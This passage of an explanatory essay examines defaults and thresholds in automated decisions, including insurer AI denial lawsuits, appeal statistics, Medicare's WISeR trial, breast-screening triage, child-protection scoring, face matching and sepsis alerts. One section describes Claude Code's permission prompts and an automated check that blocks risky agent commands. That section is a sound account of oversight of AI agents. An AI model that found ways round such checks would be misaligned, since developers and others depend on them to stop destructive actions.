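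The court has dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim. According to Cigna's summary of the ruling, they could not point to anything in their health plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. Some plaintiffs can still pursue claims that Cigna broke its duty to act in its members' interests and that it violated California's unfair competition law. The unfair competition claim is based on the state's requirement that physicians decide what is medically necessary.

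By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask to represent a wider class, and Cigna until January 2027 to respond. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut, and neither court has yet decided whether the doctors' review was adequate.

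### UnitedHealth's forecast of recovery times

The dispute over UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool built by its subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care they will need after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, when he was 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

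The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict software in place of the doctors who should have decided coverage. UnitedHealth denies using it to make those decisions, and the court has left that question for later. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), a ruling on which documents the company must hand over, explains that federal law displaced several of the claims but that the plaintiffs can still argue breach of contract. They can do so because UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

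Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, cites press reports on naviHealth's internal documents. According to them, the company set a target in 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If these reports are right, the forecast would have determined most decisions even if a person made every one.

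The court also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This suggests that the tool increased refusals, but the company may have changed other things at the same time. Such care also includes stays in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, and UnitedHealth has given evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those. A fairer test would compare refusals in nursing facilities, where naviHealth does use the tool, with refusals in these two types of hospital.

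*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The defence matters because the plaintiffs want compensation for premiums they say were too high for the service they got. They object in the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the company raised it more than a year too late.

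### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The complaint about nH Predict alleges that about 90 percent of the refusals were overturned when patients appealed, but also that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Potter traces the 90 percent error rate often given in social media posts to this complaint. Out of 1,000 refusals, there would be about two appeals and perhaps two reversals, so the figure doesn't show how many of the other 998 refusals were wrong.

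Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole, the private plans the government pays to cover older Americans. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for prior authorization in 2024, or 7.7 percent of the total, according to the American Hospital Association's summary *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* gives an appeal rate of 11.5 percent, up from 7.5 percent in 2019. Of those appeals, 80.7 percent succeeded at least in part.

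Patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 refusals and won about 380,000 of those appeals. They did not challenge the remaining 3.6 million. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, at least 9 percent of all refusals were wrong. The share could be as high as 98 percent if every unchallenged refusal was also wrong, and the published rates don't show where in that range it falls.

The table shows two invented insurers that would publish the same rates. It assumes that appeals always reach the right answer.

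| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 800 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 96 | 96 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 24 | 24 |
| Appeal rate | 12% | 12% |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong refusals nobody appeals | 104 | 704 |

At insurer A, people are good at recognising a mistaken refusal. Almost half of those wrongly refused file an appeal, compared with 3 percent of those correctly refused. At insurer B, people are equally likely to appeal whether the refusal was right or wrong, so the appealed refusals are a representative sample of all refusals.

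Real insurers could resemble either A or B. Doctors' offices have limited time, so they probably appeal their strongest cases, which points towards A. An appeal may also succeed because the office sends a document it left out the first time, in which case the original refusal was arguably correct given what the insurer had. But people don't reliably act when they have a lot to lose, as the drug plan lottery showed, and a very sick patient may be the least able to appeal, which points towards B.

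Independent experts can measure how often refusals are wrong by checking a random sample of them, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did this for refusals from one week in June 2019 at 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage companies. Its 2022 report found that 13 percent of the refused requests for prior authorization met Medicare's coverage rules. Of the refused claims for payment after treatment, 18 percent met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own billing rules.

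So the error rate was far below 80 percent, and in this respect the insurers looked more like A. The sample is old and has only 250 refusals of each type, and insurers have since changed their software. If the 13 percent figure still held in 2024, insurers would have wrongly refused more than 500,000 requests that year.

Even a perfect sample of refusals would miss some patients. KFF's figures exclude requests that doctors withdrew or insurers dismissed (Becker's Payer Issues, *53 million Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests in 2024*). They also cannot include treatments that doctors never requested because the paperwork seemed hopeless.

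### Laws that require a clinician only for refusals

Some states' laws treat approvals and refusals differently. Under the California statute that the plaintiffs cite against Cigna, only a physician or another qualified clinician may refuse or change a request on grounds of medical necessity. The statute puts no such limit on approvals. Since January 2025, California has also expressly barred AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on those grounds.

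A 2025 Texas law prohibits automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each one without relying solely on someone else's recommendation. Insurers in both states can still approve a request in seconds with no human involved.

Requiring a clinician makes refusals more expensive, but how much more depends on the time the clinician takes. If a clinician is paid $150 an hour, for example, a ten-minute review costs the insurer $25, while a ten-second review costs about 40 cents, too little to discourage it from refusing a $350 test. Arizona tries to prevent ten-second reviews by requiring individual review, but to enforce this, a regulator would need to see how long reviewers spend on each case.

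The state laws also leave out many patients. They generally don't apply to health plans in which employers pay their staff's medical bills themselves, and those plans cover most Americans with insurance through work. Federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, but it similarly requires a suitable clinician to review a request before the plan refuses it as medically unnecessary.

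A few states deal with delay by changing what happens when the insurer does nothing. Michigan law treats a request as approved if the insurer neither decides nor asks for more information by the deadline. The state's unemployment agency once did roughly the opposite by treating claimants' silence as proof of fraud.

#### The insurers' pledge

In June 2025 the major insurers voluntarily promised measures similar to those these laws require. They said they would answer at least 80 percent of electronic approval requests in real time in 2027, if the requests included all the necessary documents. They also said medical professionals would continue to review any request left unapproved for clinical reasons.

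The 80 percent target is a share of approvals, so an insurer could meet it while refusing more requests than before. The target also leaves out requests with incomplete paperwork, which probably cause the most trouble. The target year has not started, so nobody knows yet whether the insurers will keep this part of the promise.

Insurers' statistics about speed also need careful reading. California Insider quotes a spokesman for CVS Health, which owns the insurer Aetna, saying that the company approves more than 95 percent of "all eligible prior authorizations" within 24 hours, many of them instantly. The same article lists CVS Health among the insurers that refused more than 10 percent of Medicare Advantage requests. Both figures can be true if "eligible" excludes some requests, or if the company refuses far fewer requests in its other plans.

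The public seems to want human review, at least when asked in general terms. In a Pew survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, only 5 percent were open to AI deciding insurance claims without human review, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Reject Use of AI for Medical and Coverage Decisions* (2026). Almost half wanted AI to have no part in those decisions. People who were picturing a refusal might mind automatic approvals much less.

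### Medicare's trial of advance approval

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has mostly had the opposite default to private plans. Doctors treated patients first and billed afterwards, and only a short list of services needed advance approval. A drawback is that doctors paid for each procedure have a reason to do more of them. Officials argue that advance approval reduces fraud and contains spending.

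On 1 January 2026 Medicare began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which changed the default for certain services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. These services, such as steroid injections in the spine, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, often bring patients little benefit. Six private companies review requests for them with the help of AI. Yaver (2026), who criticizes the trial in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, notes that Medicare announced it within days of celebrating insurers' promise to cut back on prior authorization.

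The companies earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. Hanson describes two safeguards in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. A human clinician must review every refusal, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

The second safeguard works only if people appeal. In traditional Medicare, they appealed 6.4 percent of refused requests in 2022, according to KFF. If 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded, as in the private plans, a company would lose its payment on about 5 percent of its refusals. Appeals may be more common under WISeR, but they would have to be several times more common to change the incentive much.

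Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reported that doctors and patients found the process full of red tape in its first months, and one person called it "horrendous". Between January and March, Medicare officials wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals they questioned.

These letters are public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. Writing for the group, Cohen (2026) says in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records show widespread delays and refusals and include reports of harm to patients. In *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, Terzo (2026) highlights 5,944 refusals and a wait of 83 days. The long wait is hard to defend whatever the final decision. The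 number of refusals is harder to interpret, since a trial aimed at wasteful treatment should refuse some requests.

The evidence on how much treatment fell is better. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 percent in the six states relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20 percent. Services outside the trial did not change significantly, so the fall probably came from the new requirement rather than a general decline in treatment. The counts include patients who weren't on Medicare and didn't need approval, which suggests the fall was larger among those who did.

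That is a large effect for six months, and if most of the procedures avoided were useless, patients benefited as well as taxpayers. But the study counts procedures and doesn't assess whether each patient needed one. Some of the fall will have come from refusals and delays, and some from doctors who stopped requesting approval. When a doctor doesn't request a procedure that would have helped a patient, there is no refusal for the patient to appeal or for an auditor to review.

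### Approving an AI agent's actions

The same choice arises with AI coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before many of these actions, so an action did not happen if the developer did nothing.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. As with the British immigration caseworkers, a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are routine.

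Anthropic tested whether people would catch a dangerous command in a study of 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research vendor. Partway through a coding session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, while an automated check that reviews each action and blocks the ones it judges risky stopped 89 percent.

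On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. Enterprise customers still had to opt in at first. In October the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. If the user does nothing, a command now goes ahead unless the check blocks it.

The gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is so large that it probably reflects a real difference, but the company was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Developers protecting their own code might do better. The comparison used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check blocks safe ones.

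A wrongly blocked command is easy to notice because the developer wanted the work done and is often there to see that it hasn't happened. The developer can usually then allow it. A wrongly approved command may delete data belonging to colleagues or customers who never saw the prompt. In health insurance, the mistakes that go unnoticed are usually refusals, but with coding agents they are more likely to be approvals. Automatic refusal is therefore easier to justify for a coding agent than for an insurer, provided the person who wanted the action finds out quickly and can reverse the decision.

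## Thresholds that decide which cases reach a person

Most institutions can't afford to have a person check every case, and few want software to decide them all, so they use a score to sort the cases. Cases that score above the escalation threshold go to an investigator, a second doctor or a supervisor, while the rest get less attention or none. Moving the threshold changes who gets a letter, a second look or a visit from a social worker, even if the model's predictions stay the same.

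### From a probability to an action

A benefit agency's model estimates the probability p that a claimant is ineligible. The agency can then stop or continue the payment. Let C1 be the harm from stopping an entitled person's payment, and C2 the harm from continuing to pay an ineligible person.

Stopping the payment is a mistake only if the person is entitled, which has probability 1 − p, so on average it costs (1 − p) × C1. Leaving the payment alone is a mistake only if the person is ineligible, so on average it costs p × C2. The agency should therefore stop the payment only when

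(1 − p) × C1 ≤ p × C2,

which rearranges to

p ≥ C1 / (C1 + C2).

The earlier bail and insurance examples are based on this formula. If the agency thinks a wrongful stop is four times as bad as a missed case, then C1 = 4, C2 = 1 and the threshold is 0.8. Software often ships with a threshold of 0.5, which is correct only if the two mistakes are equally bad, so an agency that keeps this setting is treating them as equal even if nobody there believes they are.

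The invented figures below show how much the choice matters. They assume that the model's probabilities are accurate.

| Probability of being ineligible | Claimants | Ineligible | Entitled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 700 | 70 | 630 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the agency stops 300 payments, 70 of them wrongly, and misses 70 ineligible people. Each wrongly stopped payment counts four times as much as a missed ineligible person, so the weighted error total is 4 × 70 + 70 = 350. With a threshold of 0.8, the agency stops 100 payments, 10 of them wrongly, and misses 210 ineligible people, for a total of 4 × 10 + 210 = 250.

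The better threshold raises the number of mistakes from 140 to 220, so the share of correct decisions falls from 86 to 78 percent. An agency that judged the system by accuracy would choose 0.5, and 60 more entitled people would lose their payments.

The right threshold also depends on what happens to people who score above it. If an official reviews the file while the payment continues, a false alarm takes some staff time and the claimant may never know. Suppose a review costs $50 and always shows whether a claim is eligible, while missing an ineligible claim costs $1,000. A review is then worthwhile whenever the probability that the claim is ineligible is above 5 percent, because 5 percent of $1,000 is $50. The same agency could sensibly review files at 5 percent and stop payments without review only at 80 percent.

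In HMRC's first child benefit rollout, a match in travel data triggered both an enquiry and an immediate suspension of payments. About 38 percent of the matched families proved ineligible. If every match had a 38 percent chance of involving an ineligible family, immediate suspension would have made sense only if wrongly suspending an eligible family was at most about 0.6 times (0.38 / 0.62) as bad as paying an ineligible one during the enquiry.

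Any threshold implicitly puts a number on the harm of a family missing rent, though officials may object that nobody can do this. If officials refuse to discuss the number, whoever configured the software chooses it.

### When a score of 80 does not mean 80 percent

The rule works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the people it scores at 0.8 are ineligible. An overconfident model might give a score of 0.8 to 1,000 people of whom only 600 are ineligible. Stopping all 1,000 payments would then wrongly stop 400. If a wrongful stop is four times as bad as a missed case, that is as bad as 1,600 missed cases. Continuing all the payments would miss only 600 cases, so the agency would do more harm by following its rule.

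A model can also be right on average but wrong about a particular group. HMRC's check had no probability score, but it had a similar problem, because a travel-data match was much weaker evidence in Northern Ireland than in the rest of the UK.

To check calibration, an agency has to find out whether a sample of people at every score are eligible, including people it would normally leave alone. If it investigates only people with high scores, it never learns how many people with low scores were ineligible.

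Many scores rank a case against other cases rather than giving a probability. A threshold of "10 out of 10" therefore determines roughly how many cases meet it but reveals little about how risky those cases are. Sweden's largest test of AI in breast screening used this kind of score.

### One reader or two

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had this standard double reading. For the other half, an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan.

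The software, Transpara, is a deep learning system, so the trial is closer to current AI than most evidence on defaults. According to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer...* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10, with settings meant to give each score to about a tenth of scans. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which turned out to be 7.2 percent of the total.

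At least one radiologist read every scan, so no woman depended on the software alone. The trial defaulted to standard double reading when the software failed to analyse a scan, which happened 342 times.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings. The table combines its results with the earlier ones from Hernström and colleagues.

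| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| False alarms, share of women screened | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found more cancer, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 against 765). Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial was designed to show that the new procedure was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and it did, but it didn't show that the procedure was better.

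The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers detected at screening, but only about 11 fewer found between screenings. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, so those women gained time. Others might never have caused trouble, and those women may have had treatment they didn't need. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is somewhat reassuring because that type is the most likely to stay harmless.

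Radiologists in the trial's AI group could also see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could turn on marks showing suspicious areas. Those marks may explain more of the extra cancers found than the routing does. The trial is therefore evidence for the combination of routing, scores and marks, used by mostly experienced radiologists at one Swedish centre.

One part of the package resembled a default recommendation. The software flagged roughly the top 1 percent of scans as extra high risk, and radiologists were instructed to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9 percent of them. If they had followed every flag, the AI group would have had several hundred more recalls than the 1,110 that took place.

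#### Where else the line could go

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading...*, an interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues on the first 80,000 women, breaks the results down by score.

| AI score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers detected | Women screened per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
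| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Even a woman with the top score had only about a 7 percent chance of having a cancer detected. That is high enough to justify a second reading, which takes a radiologist a minute or so, but far too low to justify surgery.

Lowering the threshold to 8 would have added 6,351 readings, or about 127 hours of work at the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. If the second reader had found three more cancers, which is a guess, each would have taken about 42 hours of a radiologist's time. Many women would think that time well spent, but a screening programme short of radiologists might find more cancers by using it elsewhere.

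The returns shrink quickly in data from Norway. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* applied a similar ten-point score to 13,896 past scans, chosen to include an unusually large number of cancers, some of which radiologists had missed at screening.

| Scores at or above | Share of cancers included | Share of normal scans included |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 9% |
| 9 | 87% | 18% |
| 8 | 89% | 27% |

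Each step down in the threshold raises the share of normal scans that reach a person by about nine percentage points. The first step raises the share of cancers that reach a person by seven points, and the second raises it by less than three.

A programme could also have nobody read the scans with low scores. In the Swedish interim data, that would have removed about two thirds of the remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers detected. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, a trade press article, describes a study that tried this with the same version of Transpara. The software cleared low-risk scans by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Their workload fell by 63.6 percent and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but recalls also rose, from 4.8 to 5.5 percent. About seven more women were called back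 for each additional cancer found. A woman whose cancer was missed in an automatically approved scan would have had no refusal to appeal.

### A default of investigation in Allegheny County

When a woman's mammogram score crosses the threshold, a second reader checks the image. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, an investigator visits families whose scores cross the threshold.

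People phone a hotline in Allegheny County to report children they think are at risk. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse, but a call screener decides whether to investigate most allegations of neglect. Since August 2016, screeners have used a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help them decide. The county's page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the model as still in use.

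*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a model that uses records from child protection, the courts, the jail and other county services to predict whether a court will remove a child from home within two years. Race is not an input. The model gives each child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household.

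If that score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screen shows a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number. The default is then to investigate, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case. Since November 2018, the screen has also shown a low-risk notice that recommends no investigation for some low-scoring families without young children. A screener can override this notice without anyone's approval.

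Disagreeing with the tool is therefore harder when it favours investigation. The county can defend this, since overlooking a child in danger may be far worse than an unnecessary visit. In the cost rule, this judgement corresponds to a large C2. But a large C2 lowers the threshold, so more families go through an investigation that finds nothing.

#### Did screeners follow it?

The county originally called the high-risk cases "mandatory screen-ins", but screeners and supervisors often overrode this default. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that, in decisions up to December 2017, the county investigated only 66 percent of the cases with that label.

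The tool still had an effect. Among cases that the model would put in the mandatory group if their scores were calculated correctly, the county investigated 58 percent before it adopted the tool and 71 percent afterwards.

A software fault then fed some of the data to the model incorrectly, often as zeros, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. This created an accidental experiment, and De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the decisions.

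Screeners caught many of the errors. They sent almost 60 percent of cases for investigation when the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, compared with about 30 percent of other cases with the same displayed score. They were less successful with scores that were too high. The county investigated 57 percent of the cases that carried the mandatory label by mistake. It might have investigated many of those families anyway, since it investigated around 45 percent of all cases, but the mistaken label still had most of its usual effect.

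These overrides look much better than those in the study by Angelova and colleagues, where most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest some reasons. Screeners had heard the phone call, could look up the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. A person hired today may never have made these decisions without a score. The two studies also used different tests. A screener who notices that a score is based on wrong data won't necessarily predict better than a score based on correct data.

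#### Racial gaps

Before the county began using the tool, its investigation rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for referrals involving Black children than for those involving only white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared nearly 80,000 referrals from 2010 to 2019 and found that this gap narrowed by 3.3 points after the tool was introduced. Among the highest-scoring referrals, where the default applies, it narrowed by 6.0 points, about 65 percent of the earlier gap in that group. The overall gap later widened again, but the improvement among the highest-scoring referrals lasted.

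Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county, which they disclose. The comparison also depends on nothing else having changed the gap at the same time. This is more believable because the effect is concentrated in cases where the default applies, and an unrelated reform would have had to act mainly on those same cases to produce that pattern.

Other researchers reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the GroupLens research group's summary of its own study, reports that the tool's recommendations were more racially unequal than the screeners' decisions. According to a Pulitzer Center article, the tool alone would have sent two thirds of Black children for investigation, compared with about half of all other children.

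Both findings can be right, because GroupLens compared the tool alone with screeners using it, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners using the tool with screeners before they had it. The tool alone would have produced a gap of roughly 17 points, screeners without it produced about 11, and screeners with it produced about 8. The samples differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but one simple explanation that fits them is that the score made screeners more consistent and the screeners corrected some of the inequality in the score.

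The county disputed the data behind the GroupLens study. According to *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022), county staff wrote in April 2022 that they used a different dataset for their own analysis. They also advised against the variables the researchers had used to identify children and exclude open cases. The researchers replied that they hadn't had access to the alternatives when they wrote the paper.

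The county's preferred evidence is weaker than its presentation suggests. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises an evaluation by Stanford researchers and calls the evaluation's agreement with two other studies "striking". In that evaluation, the racial gap in investigations shrank by 32 percent and the gap in removals from home disappeared, but neither change was statistically significant. The period after the tool's introduction also included the first year of the pandemic.

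The gap could have narrowed because the county investigated more white families, even if it didn't investigate fewer Black families. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the tool did add high-risk white children to the pool. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' earlier data, investigations overall fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children, but in the mandatory group they rose for both.

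A county can also narrow the racial gap without a default. In a Colorado field experiment reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), child protection workers had access to a risk score for some cases and not others. The score reduced the gap among low-risk children. According to the Allegheny summary, it removed about half of the overall gap in investigations. But Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that only 4 percent of the children in that county's system were Black, so the estimate is based on few families.

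#### Whether crossing the line helps

An investigation that finds nothing may still help the child, so it is not necessarily an error. To test this, Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey's *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* compared children just above the threshold with children just below it, who should be nearly alike except for the default. In the two months after the phone call, children above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive medical care. Their parents were also more likely to go to jail.

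That complicates the cost rule, because one investigation can protect a child and also lead to a parent losing their freedom. C1 is usually a single number for "the affected person", but an investigation affects at least two people with different interests. The result also applies only near the threshold, so it can't justify a much lower one. Families with low scores have less to gain from a visit and may have just as much to lose.

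The error rates in the 2026 study look mostly favourable. The share of referrals that the county closed but that ended with a child's removal within six months fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent for Black children and from 1.5 to 1.2 percent for white children. Investigations that led to no removal also became less common overall but more common in the highest-scoring group. One would expect this from a default of investigation, because investigators find more children in serious danger but also visit more families where the danger isn't serious enough for removal.

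### When the number of staff sets the threshold

The county investigated about 45 percent of cases both before and after it adopted the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the rate held steady because the county investigates as many cases as its resources allow. The tool changed which families the county investigated, but the number of investigations probably depended on the number of investigators.

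With a fixed number of staff, the threshold is the score of the lowest-ranked case they have time to check. A team that can check 50 of 400 cases a week takes the top 12.5 percent. If two people leave and the team can check only 30, it takes the top 7.5 percent, and some families whose scores would have led to a visit the week before no longer get one.

The rule that sets a threshold from the relative harm of the two mistakes also works in reverse. If the last case the team reaches has a 30 percent probability of a real problem, the institution is acting as though an unnecessary check were 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.4 times, as bad as a missed problem. If staff cuts raise that probability to 60 percent, the ratio becomes 1.5, even though nobody has changed their mind about the harm of either mistake.

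The default for cases nobody reviews determines whether understaffing hurts the people affected. A staff shortage costs the agency money if payments continue until someone checks, but it hurts claimants if payments stop in the meantime. HMRC, for instance, moved its payroll check to after the suspension because experienced staff weren't available. ICE's update cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds while detention remained the usual recommendation.

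Staffing limits can be a reasonable way to set a threshold. Ranking cases by risk is a better use of scarce investigators than taking cases in the order they arrive. In the Swedish trial, only about one scan in fourteen went to a second reader, and the results were good. But the organisers monitored recall rates throughout and had set in advance a minimum cancer detection rate for continuing. An agency that bases its threshold on staffing could similarly check a random sample of the cases below the threshold.

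### Thresholds that come with the software

A vendor has to set a default threshold, but it can't know how each customer will weigh false alarms against missed cases. Amazon's face-matching tool, Rekognition, came with a default similarity threshold of 80 percent, although Amazon advised police to use 99 percent.

The 80 percent is a score for how similar two faces are, not the probability that they belong to the same person. The ACLU's test on members of Congress involved about 13.4 million comparisons and produced 28 false matches, or about two per million. Even at that low rate, the software matched one member in nineteen to a stranger's arrest photograph. If the error rate stayed the same, a police force searching a database of a million photographs at the same setting would get roughly two false matches per face searched.

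Amazon responded in 2018 that it had repeated the search against more than 850,000 faces with the threshold set to 99 percent and found no false matches. A stricter threshold also misses more true matches, so a police force that wants more leads has a reason to leave the setting low.

Police may not use a threshold at all when they search for a face with recognition software. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early police customer, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not set one. Officers saw the five closest faces for each search, even when the person they were looking for wasn't in the database, so no search came back empty.

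In June 2020 Amazon banned police from using its face-matching tool for a year, and in 2021 it extended the ban until further notice. Police forces therefore no longer chose a threshold, but other customers still had to pick one or accept the default.

Hospitals face a similar choice with alerts for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within days. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold a model that scored patients' risk and alerted staff when the score crossed a threshold. In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, using a threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended.

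At that setting, the model would have raised an alert in 18 percent of stays. Only 12 percent of those alerts were for patients with sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Seven false alarms per real case could be acceptable for a disease this dangerous. The larger problem was that the model missed 67 percent of the patients who had sepsis.

A different threshold would not have solved this. Lowering it would catch more patients with sepsis but also set off alerts for many more patients without it, and raising it would do the reverse. The better a model separates the two groups, the smaller this tradeoff is. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, Epic's model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Epic had reported figures between 76 and 83 percent.

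Epic objected that the study had not accounted for the tuning hospitals have to do before they use the model. That objection is reasonable for the threshold but weaker for the 63 percent, which doesn't depend on where the threshold is. In 2022 Epic released a revised version and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' records first. A hospital that does so can also run the model for a few months without showing anyone the alerts, and see how many patients it would have flagged and missed at each possible threshold.

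## Opting out of data use and of automated decisions

A hospital might retrain a sepsis model on its patients' records, mostly without their knowledge, and then use the model to decide which new patients need a doctor's attention first. A patient might object to the use of their records or to software influencing their care, and these objections involve different rights. Opting out of data use keeps a patient's information out of the model, but the hospital can still apply the model to them. If they opt out of automated decisions instead, a human decides their case, though the hospital can still use their data. A patient who wants both protections has to make two separate requests, often under different laws.

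### Four steps to opting out

Under an opt-out rule, a person who objects has to learn that the system exists, find the control, use it in time and accept whatever they lose by using it. If everyone objects but only half of the people who reach each step get past it, the share who opt out is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25 percent.

Removing one step would only double this to 12.5 percent. For half the people to opt out, about 84 percent of those who reach each step would have to get past it.

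A low opt-out rate is therefore weak evidence of what people want. Let p be the share who would refuse if asked directly, and s the share who get past each of the four steps. The opt-out rate is then p × s⁴. If everybody objects and s is 50 percent, about 6 percent opt out. If only one person in ten objects but s is 90 percent, about 7 percent do. A company could hardly tell these two groups of users apart from its own records. It also can't treat a person who never heard of the setting as having consented, so it would have to ask a random sample of users to estimate p.

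People can fail to opt out because nobody tells them the setting exists. In 2024 the social network X switched on a setting that let its chatbot, Grok, train on users' posts. According to ABC News' *One Tech Tip*, X didn't publicise the change, and users discovered it in July. They could turn the setting off in a desktop browser but not in the mobile app.

Opt-out controls can be hard to find even for people looking for them. In 2020 Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, asked volunteers to find the link that California law required data brokers to provide for opting out of the sale of personal information. On 42.5 percent of the sites, at least one of three volunteers couldn't find it, and on 12.6 percent all three failed. Ordinary visitors, who haven't been asked to look for the link, would probably do worse.

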